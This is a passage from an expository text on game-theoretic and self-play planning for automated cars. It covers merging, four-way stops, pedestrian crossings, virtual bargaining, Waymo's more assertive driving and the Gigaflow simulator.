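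Their clearest evidence against the pure follower is a collision that happened when the team included a part of Sadigh and colleagues' calculation that the tactical level normally left out. This part estimates how each small change in the car's path alters the driver's response. With it included, the car in the second row of the table tried to merge before it had passed the driver and hit her car, in both versions of the planner. But the human driver in all these tests was a computer program, and the paper describes individual manoeuvres without giving failure rates, so it shows that the follower model can cause a collision but not how often it would.

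The planner's confidence in its model of the driver also matters. In the example, the probability that she makes room for a merging car is $1/(1+e^{-17\beta})$, because making room is 17 seconds better for her than holding her speed. The car should merge only if this probability exceeds 91%, which requires $\beta$ to be above about 0.14. Fisac and colleagues found the same pattern on their own reward scale, where the car overtook when $\beta$ was 1 and stayed behind when it was below 0.3.

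Their method handles one other driver at a time, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) reduces the computation needed for the simpler follower model by switching between driver models of different complexity. In its intermediate model, the driver pursues her own goals but assumes the car will keep a constant velocity. The planner can then compute her path once and plan around it, without a nested calculation.

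### How much weight a driver gives to others

The follower in the example makes room only to avoid a near-crash, yet people often open a gap when nobody has forced them to. Schwarting and colleagues explain this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person weighs rewards to themselves against rewards to someone else. They express it as an angle $\varphi$. If $r_1$ is a driver's own reward and $r_2$ the other party's, the driver maximises

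$$g_1=\cos(\varphi)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi)\,r_2$$

The automated car can use the same formula. If the other driver will make room, merging gives the car $2\cos\varphi-3\sin\varphi$ and waiting gives it 0. In that case, the car merges if $\tan\varphi$ is below 2/3, or $\varphi$ is below about 34 degrees.

| Orientation | Angle | Value of merging to the car | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 3.54 | Merge |
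| Egoistic | 0° | 2.00 | Merge |
| Prosocial | 45° | −0.71 | Wait |
| Altruistic | 90° | −3.00 | Wait |

For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the car will give up to $\tan\varphi$ seconds of its own time to save the other driver one second. A prosocial car weights her time and its own equally, so it won't delay her by 3 seconds to save itself 2.

Whether the human driver opens the gap unprompted depends on her angle $\varphi$. Opening it is worth $-3\cos\varphi+2\sin\varphi$ to her, which is positive only when $\varphi$ is above about 56 degrees, so even a prosocial driver would keep her place. If the car's lane were about to end and merging saved it 5 seconds rather than 2, the threshold would fall to 31 degrees and a prosocial driver would let it in. Schwarting and colleagues cite studies in which roughly half of people were prosocial and 40% individualistic, so a planner that assumes everyone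 is selfish will often be wrong.

In many traffic situations nobody is clearly the leader, so Schwarting and colleagues look for an equilibrium instead. One method, iterated best response, starts with a guess about everyone's plans, then replaces each party's plan in turn with its best response to the others until nothing changes. Because this can take too many rounds, they rewrite the separate optimisations as a single problem that standard software can solve. The equilibrium that iterated best response finds may not be the one real people follow. In the merging example, a starting guess that the driver holds her speed leads to the car waiting, while a starting guess that the car merges leads to her making room.

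The predictions were tested on 92 merges into congested traffic, recorded on US Highway 101. For each driver, the program generated the paths that different angles would produce and gave more weight to the angles whose paths came closest to what the driver did. The baseline planner treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes, and its mean squared position error was set to 1.0. On that scale, the game's error was 0.947 when all drivers were modelled as entirely selfish, 0.821 when each driver was given the single angle that best fitted the interaction, and 0.753 when the angle was updated continuously.

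Most of the 25% reduction therefore came from the angle, and only about 5 percentage points from modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers. The angle may not measure a lasting trait, though. In one recorded merge, a driver looked egoistic at 2 seconds, prosocial at 5 seconds when she dropped back, and egoistic again after the other car had merged. An angle that changes this quickly partly describes the current manoeuvre. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, but people whose lane is ending have more reason to push in, whatever their character. They tested the predictions on recorded traffic, but the planner only in simulation.

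A planner also has little evidence about a driver's angle until the two cars begin to interact. In one simulated merge, the estimate was inaccurate until the automated car neared the end of its lane, when it quickly approached the true value of 80 degrees. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had the car provoke such evidence deliberately, for instance by nudging towards another lane and watching the response. The reward for doing so is the expected reduction in uncertainty plus the usual reward for progress:

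$$r_R=H(b^t)-H(b^{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}$$

Here $b^t$ is the planner's belief about the driver at time $t$, $H$ measures how uncertain that belief is, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of reaching the goal. Suppose half of drivers always make room for a merging car and half never do. When the car nudges, the first kind ease off 80% of the time and the second kind 20%. If the driver eases off once, the chance that she is the first kind rises to 80%, still below the required 91%. If she eases off again at a second, independent nudge, it rises to 94% and the car can merge. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues found that probing significantly outperformed passive observation. But each nudge disturbs the driver, even one who would never have made room.

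### Combining learned prediction with a game

Modern prediction programs learn from large collections of recorded driving, but most planners use their forecasts only to discard unsafe paths. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, use the forecasts as the starting point for iterated best response. Their planner, BIBeR, begins with 128 candidate paths for the automated car. A learned predictor supplies five possible paths for each nearby vehicle, with a probability for each. All the paths cover the next 4 seconds and stay fixed from then on. Only their weights change:

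$$w_{i,l}^{k+1}=w_{i,l}^{k}\,e^{c_iR_{i,l}^{k}}$$

In this formula, $w_{i,l}^k$ is the weight of path $l$ for vehicle $i$ after $k$ rounds, and $R_{i,l}^k$ is that path's reward given the current weights of the other vehicles' paths. Paths lose reward if they collide with other vehicles' likely paths or come too close to them. The automated car's paths also gain reward for progress and comfort. In each of ten rounds, BIBeR updates the automated car's weights first and then those of each other vehicle. It then multiplies the final weights by the original probabilities.

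The number $c_i$, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence that vehicle $i$ responds as the game predicts. It rises when the game's forecast matches the vehicle's latest movement better than the original forecast did. Suppose the predictor gives an 80% chance that the driver will hold her speed and a 20% chance that she will brake. Holding her speed would conflict with the car's favoured path, so it has a reward of −1.5, while braking has a reward of 0. With full confidence, one update multiplies the weight of holding her speed by $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22, and the probability of braking rises from 20% to 53%. With a confidence of 0.2, it rises only to 25%.

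Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving, and on interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenarios that run in nuPlan. Thirty of these are lane changes in light, medium or dense traffic. The most useful comparison is with SPDM, which generates BIBeR's candidate paths. SPDM can also choose among them itself, assuming that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, so it represents the obstacle model. The scores below combine safety, progress and comfort, and higher is better.

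| Scenarios | Simulated traffic | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| interPlan lane changes | Learned from human driving | 63.40 | 70.03 |
| interPlan lane changes | Rule-based | 84.07 | 81.17 |
| Selected hard scenarios | Learned from human driving | 75.01 | 75.72 |
| Random ordinary scenarios | Learned from human driving | 89.50 | 86.50 |

BIBeR scored about a tenth higher than SPDM on lane changes among simulated drivers trained on human driving. It did slightly worse than SPDM when the other cars followed a fixed rule, and the learned predictor forecast those cars badly. A variant that first removes paths likely to conflict with traffic moving at constant velocity scored 84.53 with the rule-following cars, almost the same as SPDM. The results suggest that modelling mutual influence helps in tight merges but adds little in ordinary driving.

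On lane changes, BIBeR did much better than SPDM at keeping a safe time margin before a possible collision, scoring 87 against 67. Its progress score was slightly lower, at 50.3 against 52.0, so the gain did not come from faster merging. Its comfort score was also lower, at 73 against 93. The test covered only 30 scenarios and used one learned imitation of human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues acknowledge that simulated traffic covers only some of the ways people behave.

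Repeating the best-response step barely changed the score, which was 89.89 after one round and 90.92 after ten in a test on random scenarios. The order of updates mattered far more. When BIBeR updated the automated car last, the car adapted to the others and its performance dropped significantly. Updating the car first lets the others adapt to it, so BIBeR's success still depends partly on treating the car as a leader. The other drivers in BIBeR's game have no reward for progress. Their desire to make progress is represented only in the predictor's original probabilities, so they are more likely to give way than the driver in the example.

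BIBeR is also currently too slow to use in a car. A planner that updates ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per update, but BIBeR took 183 milliseconds with one round and 257 with ten. Distelzweig and colleagues expect a more efficient implementation to be fast enough.

### The cost to courteous drivers

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes how the usual planning method can exploit drivers who make room. If the model predicts that a driver will yield, the car can merge in front to "manipulate the user" and increase its own reward. In the paper's example, a hundred such merges would save the car 200 seconds and delay other people by 300.

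Estimating each driver's orientation makes it easier to single out the considerate ones. In a left turn simulated by Schwarting and colleagues, the automated car waited for two egoistic drivers and turned in front of an altruistic one, who slowed down for it. This is sensible on a single occasion, but if every automated car did it, courteous drivers would bear most of the delay. They might then stop making room, as the drivers around the taxis in the earlier example learned to cut in. Merging in the example is worthwhile only if more than ten drivers in eleven make room, so a small change in drivers' habits would make it a bad choice.

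Defenders of the follower model can reply that the car's objective is at fault. Fisac and colleagues note that a designer can penalise the car for making others manoeuvre abruptly. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) keeps the assumption that the driver only responds, but aims for behaviour considerate towards her. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of the research by Sadigh and colleagues, describes influencing drivers as a way to achieve safer outcomes. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that making the car prosocial may be desirable, although they also mention making it more competitive during merges.

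Including the driver's interests in the car's objective would prevent the merge in the example, but it requires a common scale for the two rewards. The example measures both in seconds. A reward function inferred from someone's driving has no natural unit, because doubling all its values leaves the driver's best choices unchanged. But that doubling would make the car stop merging at an angle of 18 degrees instead of 34.

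## Who goes first: four-way stops, narrow roads and pedestrian crossings

Merging drivers have to settle who goes first within seconds because the gap closes or the lane ends, but nothing forces a decision at a kerb or a stop line. Two parties can each wait for the other, or both start, stop and start again. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen found this to be the main problem when they studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars for *The Halting Problem* (2023). The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of their scenes, in which a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no marked crossing. A driverless car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves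 off too, and they jump back onto the pavement.

The family waved the car on, but they took its stop as an offer to let them go first and went just as it set off. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, explain that when a self-driving car stops, other people often cannot tell whether it is yielding to them. Some cars appear to wait for another vehicle and then start just as it moves, which leaves both vehicles stuck. The paper also describes cleaning robots that the team filmed for six hours at a large European airport, and discusses how a robot's sudden stop can make people nearby stop too, unsure whether to go or wait.

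Trautman's cafeteria robot froze when its planner could not find a safe path. At the kerb, either the car or the family could safely have gone first, and the car's stop made it harder for the family to tell which would.

Four-way stops, where every road into a junction has a stop sign, cause similar trouble. Drivers are supposed to leave in the order they arrived, which is often hard to judge. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (updated March 2026), Brown describes filming self-driving cars at such junctions in the United States. The cars drive up, stop and take a very long time to decide. Sometimes they then start at the same time as another car and stop again. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) adds that a self-driving car may stop merely because another driver is slow to enter the junction.

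The footage in these studies is better evidence of how a stand-off unfolds than of how often one happens, which the studies do not measure. People are more likely to post a video of a confused encounter than of an uneventful junction, and Brown's group analysed short sequences closely instead of counting them.

### A game of chicken at the stop line

Suppose an automated car and a human driver reach a four-way stop at the same time on crossing roads. The numbers below are invented.

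| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | Car +2, driver 0 | Car −100, driver −100 |
| Car yields | Car −1, driver −1 | Car 0, driver +2 |

Game theorists call this chicken. Each party would like the other to give way, but the worst result comes when neither does. If neither party randomises, the game has two equilibria. Either the autonomous car goes and the human driver yields, or the driver goes and the car yields.

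A planner built on the single-agent model needs only the probability $p$ that the driver yields. Going is worth $2p-100(1-p)$ and yielding is worth $-p$, so going is better when

$$p>\frac{100}{103}\approx 97.1\%$$

If human drivers yield in about half of all ties, a planner that uses this rate will always wait.

The car can also watch the other driver while it waits. Her intention is then a hidden part of the state, as in the partially observed decision process. Suppose that in any half-second she has a 90% chance of staying still if she means to yield and a 20% chance if she means to go. If the car starts from even odds and she stays still, its estimate of the probability that she is yielding rises to 82% after half a second, 95% after one second and 99% after a second and a half, at which point the car sets off. But the driver has been watching the car stand still for just as long. If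 she reasons the same way, she decides that the car is yielding and sets off too. This would produce the false starts that Brown's group filmed, though they could see only the cars' behaviour, not their software.

The planner could add the driver's own estimate of the car to the hidden state. That estimate depends on how she expects the car to behave, which depends on how its planner predicts she will behave. An equilibrium gives one consistent set of predictions for both. If nothing distinguishes the two parties, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to yield with probability 100/103, which leaves the other indifferent between going and yielding. Both then yield in 94% of ties, exactly one goes in 5.7%, and both go in just under 0.09%, or about one tie in 1,200. Each party loses 0.97 on average.

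Letting two stopped drivers try again after they both wait makes things worse. If each loses 1 every time they both wait, then in the symmetric equilibrium each driver goes about 10% of the time. The stand-off lasts five tries on average, about one stand-off in eighteen ends with both drivers going, and each driver loses 8.6 on average. Real drivers do better partly because they can see each other start and brake in time.

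A convention does better still. If both parties know that the car on the right goes first in a tie, that car gets 2 and the other gets 0. Even the car that yields is better off than in the randomising equilibrium, and neither gains by being the only one to break the convention. The opposite convention would work equally well if everybody followed it.

A single-agent planner can follow a convention without representing it as one. If its data show that drivers nearly always yield to a car on their right, then $p$ is above 97% when its own car is on the right and close to zero when it is on the left, and the ordinary calculation picks the correct action both times. This works only if drivers follow the convention that reliably. Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter, said in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that people don't always default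 to the car on the right, and that the more assertive driver usually goes.

### What the two drivers would agree to

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater and his colleagues think people settle such cases through a kind of imagined negotiation. *Negotiating the traffic* (Chater, Misyak et al., 2019) starts from the circularity described above. If each driver tries to predict the other's path as though it were a moving object's, each forecast depends on the other, so neither can be completed before the other.

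The circularity appears even when nobody's interests conflict. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) uses a game called Hi–Lo, in which two players separately choose "Hi" or "Lo". They get 10 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses Hi. But each player's best response is only to match the other's choice, and a player who tries to predict that choice by simulating the other's thinking has to simulate someone who is simulating her.

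In the proposed approach, virtual bargaining, each party asks what the two would agree to if they could talk it over, then carries out its part of that agreement. This replaces two predictions that depend on each other with a single question that both parties can answer separately, but it works only if the answer is obvious to both.

Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments*, give a formal version. Nothing enforces an imagined agreement, so a party considers two cases: everyone keeps to the agreement, or she keeps to it while the others do whatever suits them best. The lower of her two payoffs is her worst payoff, $w$. An agreement is feasible if no party can raise its own worst payoff by changing only its own part. From the feasible agreements, the parties choose the one with the largest product

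$$(w_1-d_1)(w_2-d_2)$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the payoffs the parties get if they fail to agree. Melkonyan and colleagues set each one at the lowest of that party's worst payoffs across the feasible agreements. In their example, three feasible agreements have worst payoffs of (2, 2), (7, 9) and (8, 8), so the disagreement payoff is 2 for both players. The products of the players' gains over 2 are 0, 35 and 36, and they choose the third agreement because its product is the largest.

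At the stop line, "car first" and "driver first" are both feasible. The randomising equilibrium is too, because every equilibrium is feasible under the definition. It sets the disagreement payoffs at −0.97, so the product is 2.97 × 0.97 = 2.88 for either order. The theory therefore implies that exactly one of them should go, but does not determine which. A difference between the parties can break the tie. If the driver has a queue behind her and going first is worth 4 to her side instead of 2, the product is 4.81 when she goes first and 2.83 when the car does, so the car should yield. This requires the planner to have information about the queue, and the driver to know that it does.

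In Chater and colleagues' example, an obstruction partly blocks a road. Car A has to pull into the oncoming lane to get past, and car C is approaching in that lane. C is moving slowly, and unless it speeds up, A can get past before it arrives. A natural rule would give C priority because it is staying in its lane. But letting A through would barely delay C, while waiting could delay A a good deal, so two drivers who could discuss it would presumably send A first. On this version of the example, virtual bargaining gives a sensible answer that the simple rule misses.

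The bargaining approach has more trouble when C signals. If C indicates left and there is a side road opposite the obstruction, C seems about to turn where A needs to go, so A should wait. If there is also a small driveway that C could turn into, the same indicator may mean that C is leaving the space free. A cannot work out what the two would agree until it knows where C is going. Flashed headlights are harder still, because they can mean either "go ahead" or "I'm coming". Either meaning would work if both drivers chose the same one. Chater and colleagues say the right reading may depend on changes in speed and on informal local norms. In these cases the outcome depends mostly on facts about the road and local custom, and the bargaining comes afterwards. Chater and colleagues present the idea as a research programme and report no trial of it in traffic.

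Both papers on the theory describe its limits. Melkonyan and colleagues accept that people cannot reliably form a tacit agreement when the outcome of the imagined bargaining is unclear. Misyak and colleagues add that each party must know the relevant facts, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on. Without this shared knowledge, people communicate, sometimes with only a nod or a glance. *Analysis of driver and pedestrian gesture use in the Boston area* (2025) used video of drivers yielding to pedestrians and found that gestures were more common where the right of way was ambiguous than where rules settled it. Drivers used them to sort out who should go, and pedestrians used them to say thank you.

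A driverless car has no driver to nod to other road users, but Brown suggests that it could communicate through its movement, using gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping to make and accept offers. In the Stockholm University account, his colleague Hannah Pelikan says that if people are making space for the car, it should accelerate quickly and take the opportunity, because hesitation creates new uncertainty.

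Movement raises a further problem for the theory. Melkonyan and colleagues show that if the parties see every move and can renegotiate at each step, virtual bargaining gives the same answer as ordinary reasoning backward from the end of the game. Suppose the driver and the car would have agreed that the driver goes first, but the car pulls out before she does. Once the car is committed, her best response is to yield. The junction has become a game of leader and follower, in which moving first matters more than the imagined agreement.

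Team reasoning is another attempt to end the circularity. Each party asks what would be best for the group and does its share. At the stop line this gives the same result as virtual bargaining, including the tie, but the two theories differ on how to divide a gain. In Melkonyan and colleagues' example, the agreements worth (7, 9) and (8, 8) both add up to 16, so a team that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either, while virtual bargainers choose the equal split. Misyak and colleagues note that theorists usually apply team reasoning to people with overlapping interests, whereas opponents can strike a virtual bargain too.

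Level-k models stop the regress after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player follows a simple non-strategic rule, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If level 0 means choosing at random, then with the payoffs above, a level-1 driver yields, a level-2 driver goes and a level-3 driver yields. Two drivers at the same level above 0 therefore either both go or both yield, which doesn't settle who goes first.

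Focal points are solutions that stand out for some reason other than their payoffs. "The car on the right" is one, and it breaks a tie that neither team reasoning nor virtual bargaining can break. Misyak and colleagues' formal definition uses only payoffs and leaves out such labels, though they hope to extend it. They also suggest that earlier bargains serve as precedents, which would explain how a convention starts. They list experiments to distinguish virtual bargaining from its rivals as future work. For someone designing a car, the choice between these theories probably matters less than the tie neither can break, since even with a correct theory of bargaining, the planner would still need to know the local convention.

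Chater and colleagues mention that automated vehicles could avoid most of this by looking highly distinctive and behaving in a simple, predictable way, so that people would adjust to them. A car that always gives way would be about as predictable as possible.

### A car that always gives way

Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, treated crossing the road as a game of chicken in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers because a driver might not stop. An automated car is designed to avoid risk, so once people know that it will stop, they have no reason to wait for it.

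A small difference in reliability can change what a pedestrian does. Suppose stepping out at once saves her 5 seconds, and being hit is as bad for her as losing 100,000 seconds. She should step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 20,000. She therefore waits for every human driver if human drivers fail to stop one time in a hundred, but never waits for an automated car that fails less than one time in 20,000.

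When pedestrians always step out because the car always yields, the car's best response is to keep yielding, so the situation is an equilibrium. New data would only confirm the policy, because they would show pedestrians stepping out nearly every time. Always yielding is therefore performatively stable, meaning that it is the best policy for the behaviour it produces. It may still be a poor policy for a passenger on a street where a hundred people are waiting to cross. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050.

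He sees some benefit in this. According to UC Santa Cruz, he thinks automated cars may encourage a shift towards neighbourhoods built around pedestrians, even if the cars' strategic disadvantage slows them down and holds back their adoption. The 5 seconds are a gain for the pedestrian, so a utility function that counted third parties equally with passengers might favour the car that yields.

Virtual bargaining would not do much to restore the car's turn either. If the car's loss from a collision at the four-way stop is 1,000 instead of 100, and the human driver's loss stays the same, the product is 2.96 if the driver goes first and 2.91 if the car does. This slightly favours the driver, because the party known to fear a collision more has the weaker bargaining position. Misyak and colleagues make the same point with a despot and a servant who have to move a table and both know, without speaking,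 that the servant will walk round to the far end.

Millard-Ball's argument holds only if pedestrians can recognise an automated car. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports his caveat that, while these cars are being introduced gradually, pedestrians may not be able to tell which cars are automated and may therefore wait. On the numbers above, if automated cars always stop, human drivers fail to stop one time in a hundred, and nobody can tell them apart, a pedestrian should wait unless more than 99.5% of cars are automated. This uncertainty does not protect a robotaxi with a company's name on the door and sensors on the roof, because pedestrians can recognise it.

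Some everyday evidence suggests that people learn how local drivers behave and cross accordingly. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts residents of a busy street in Rome, who cross calmly and assertively, with tourists, who hesitate and then dash. Experimental evidence is less direct. The University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026) describes an augmented-reality study, led jointly with the South Korean university KAIST, in which runners were much more likely than walkers to take risks when crossing roads and junctions around self-driving cars. That comparison is between two kinds of pedestrian, so it does not test Millard-Ball's argument. A test would need to have the same people repeatedly encounter recognisable automated cars and ordinary cars, and measure whether they step out in front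 of the automated ones more often as they learn.

His premise that automated cars are cautious depends on their makers' choices, which have differed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compared recordings of automated cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and from Lyft at junctions without traffic lights. Waymo's cars drove about as fast as human drivers, and sometimes faster. Lyft's drove more slowly and more uniformly, and the study suggests that human drivers might find such overcautious behaviour harder to predict.

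But a company cannot get its cars their turn back just by abandoning caution. In Millard-Ball's game, pedestrians stay on the kerb because they might be hit, and no company could set out to hit one person in 10,000 to deter the rest. It can be more assertive with other drivers, who can see a car start to move and who also lose time in a stand-off. It can have the car take its turn promptly and stop only for those who are actually in the way.

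### Waymo's cars become "confidently assertive"

Waymo made a change of this kind in San Francisco. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that for years the company's cars were the most polite on the road. They waited if they reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, and they let in drivers trying to get around a car turning left. Bindley told NPR that other drivers could be sure a Waymo would let them go, so people had learned the first thing Millard-Ball's argument requires. She doesn't establish how many took advantage of it.

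Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for operating at a larger scale in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One of his examples closely resembles Chater and colleagues' blocked road. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either. A human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. She used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown but now finds that the cars manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better.

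At a four-way stop, a Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to go first, according to Bindley's account on NPR. This makes sense in a game of chicken, because a car that waits when it is its turn breaks the convention, just as one that goes out of turn does, and leaves the other driver to guess what happens next. If the other driver also waits, both lose time.

Some of the behaviour people described to Bindley goes beyond taking a turn. One driver was following two Waymos when they changed lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo avoided waiting its turn by moving off alongside the car next to it, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn in September 2025. A resident passed on a friend's story of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, although Waymo says its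 cars are designed to come to a full stop. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents of rule-breaking, but said that the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road and that these rules can conflict. Conflicting rules explain the delivery truck incident, but none of the other incidents seems to involve them.

Marc Schreiber's complaint is about a change in how Waymo's cars behave. He was on a crosswalk in front of one, and it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front end. This caught him off guard, and he guessed, correctly, that the company had made its cars more aggressive. Many human drivers do the same and pedestrians expect it of them, but he had learned to expect something else of a Waymo. A software update can quickly change how a whole fleet behaves, while each person who meets the cars has to discover the change separately. Until everyone has, some people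 will follow the old convention while the cars follow the new one, which is when a person and a Waymo are most likely to go at the same time.

Waymo answers worries about safety with its crash record. When Bindley's article appeared in December 2025, a spokeswoman said that the cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver across San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta. The company reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. If that is right, how courteously the cars drive matters little compared with the injuries avoided, and both passengers and pedestrians have reason to prefer them to human drivers.

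The figure comes from the company, however, and as reported it does not separate the assertive driving from the earlier polite driving. Suppose that the cars drove 90 million of those miles politely and 10 million assertively, and that the rate of serious crashes doubled after the change. The overall reduction would fall only from 91% to about 90%. Serious injuries are also a poor measure of how well a car takes turns with other road users at low speed, where most failures cause delay or frighten someone, so the figure would not include encounters like Schreiber's.

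Removing the driver doesn't guarantee a low crash rate, either. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco up to August 2023, using records from regulators and companies. Automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. The driverless cars of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in the city, crashed significantly more often. The records end two years before the behaviour Bindley describes, so they cannot show whether assertive driving made Waymo's cars more or less safe.

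Robotaxis still hesitate. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (May 2026) reports that supporters point to sharply lower rates of pedestrian injury, while a reader describes Waymos that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles, causing confusion and traffic jams. A more assertive car will take its turn more often, but it still has to recognise when someone is letting it go first.

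## Driving policies trained against copies of themselves

The planners described so far learn how other drivers respond from recorded traffic, from a model of a driver's rewards or from a local rule. In self-play, a policy instead learns by driving in a simulated town among cars that run the same policy. Training adjusts the policy towards whatever earned each car more reward, so the surrounding traffic improves along with it. Programs reached superhuman play at chess and Go this way, without studying human games.

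*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, applied self-play to driving on a far larger scale than earlier attempts. Its results are a good defence of the textbook agent, because they suggest that a driver maximising only its own reward may learn to share a road if it learns among others doing the same.

### How Gigaflow trains its drivers

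The Gigaflow simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. One neural network controls them all, from lorries to pedestrians. For each one, it receives the position, speed and size of nearby road users, but not their destinations or what they are rewarded for. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving.

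Each driver's reward has nine terms, none of which rewards giving way. Three reward reaching waypoints, keeping to the lane and moving forward. The other six penalise colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light and, very slightly, taking time.

The simulator draws most of the weights on these terms at random for each driver and gives the network that driver's weights as an input, so a single network learns many driving styles. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a smaller version built at the University of Tartu. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 to a driver's reward, and a collision at $v$ metres per second subtracts $C(1+0.1v)$, where $C$ lies between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a collision cancels the reward from about seven waypoints for a driver with $C=0.9$, but less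 than half the reward from one waypoint for a driver with $C=0.05$. Drivers with $C$ below 0.1 took part in 49% of collisions, although fewer than a fifth of all pairs of drivers include one.

Gigaflow also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake hard for no reason. Drivers can't see each other's weights or defects, so each has to allow for nearby drivers being reckless or inattentive.

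### Results, all from simulation

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three public benchmarks it had not been trained on. CARLA stages hazards on routes of one to three kilometres, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recorded driving. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Best earlier result | Gigaflow | How the other cars behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | 88.3 | 94.7 | Fixed rules and staged events |
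| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 | Start where recorded cars were, then follow a rule |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.16 | Follow recorded paths, with a rule setting their speed |

The Waymax score is the team's own combination of progress, collisions and leaving the road. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the team judged that five of those collisions were avoidable and the policy's fault.

In these tests, the scenes and many of the paths come from human driving, but a car-following formula controls when the other cars speed up and brake. The paper's description of them as tests among recorded human drivers is therefore overstated. Gigaflow scored 0.62 on a separate test of realism, which compares simulated movements with recorded ones. The recorded human driving scores 0.72, and even a policy that leaves everybody standing still scores 0.50.

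In a test where the policy drove among copies of itself, it averaged 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. But for this test the team set every copy to drive cautiously, removed the noise from the cars' controls, made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side, and had the policy choose actions 15 times a second instead of about three. The figure therefore measures how safely cautious copies drive around one another, and few of the vehicles a robotaxi encounters will be driven by such copies.

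### Merging and yielding without a rule for either

The drivers learned to take turns where lanes join, to clear gridlock and to cross junctions without traffic lights. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway. After a billion training steps, the cars avoided one another and sometimes changed lanes, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, cars from every lane merged reliably. In another test, the policy turned left across traffic if the oncoming car gave way, and waited if it didn't.

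None of these drivers puts any weight on another driver's reward, so in Schwarting and colleagues' terms they all have an angle of zero. They give way because a crash lowers their own reward too, and because the car alongside may be one that won't stop. Each is an ordinary maximiser, trained in what Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call a partially observed stochastic game, the multi-player version of the textbook's partially observed decision process. The usual planner may therefore need to be trained among other agents, rather than replaced by a new kind of agent. The method resembles planning by iterated best response, except that the policy adjusts to other drivers before the car reaches the road.

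The Tartu policy also sometimes gave way to pedestrians, although its reward had no term for how it treated them. When a simulated pedestrian stood waiting to cross, the car stopped in 39% of tests. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding but call the behaviour inconsistent.

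The case for training against other learners is also weaker than Gigaflow's scores suggest. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with a version in which the policy controlled only one car. The average scores were comparable, with no consistent advantage for self-play, even though the self-play versions had twice as many training updates. That may be because rule-following traffic is enough preparation for many current benchmarks, in which case those benchmarks can't measure what self-play adds.

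### Two safe populations that collide

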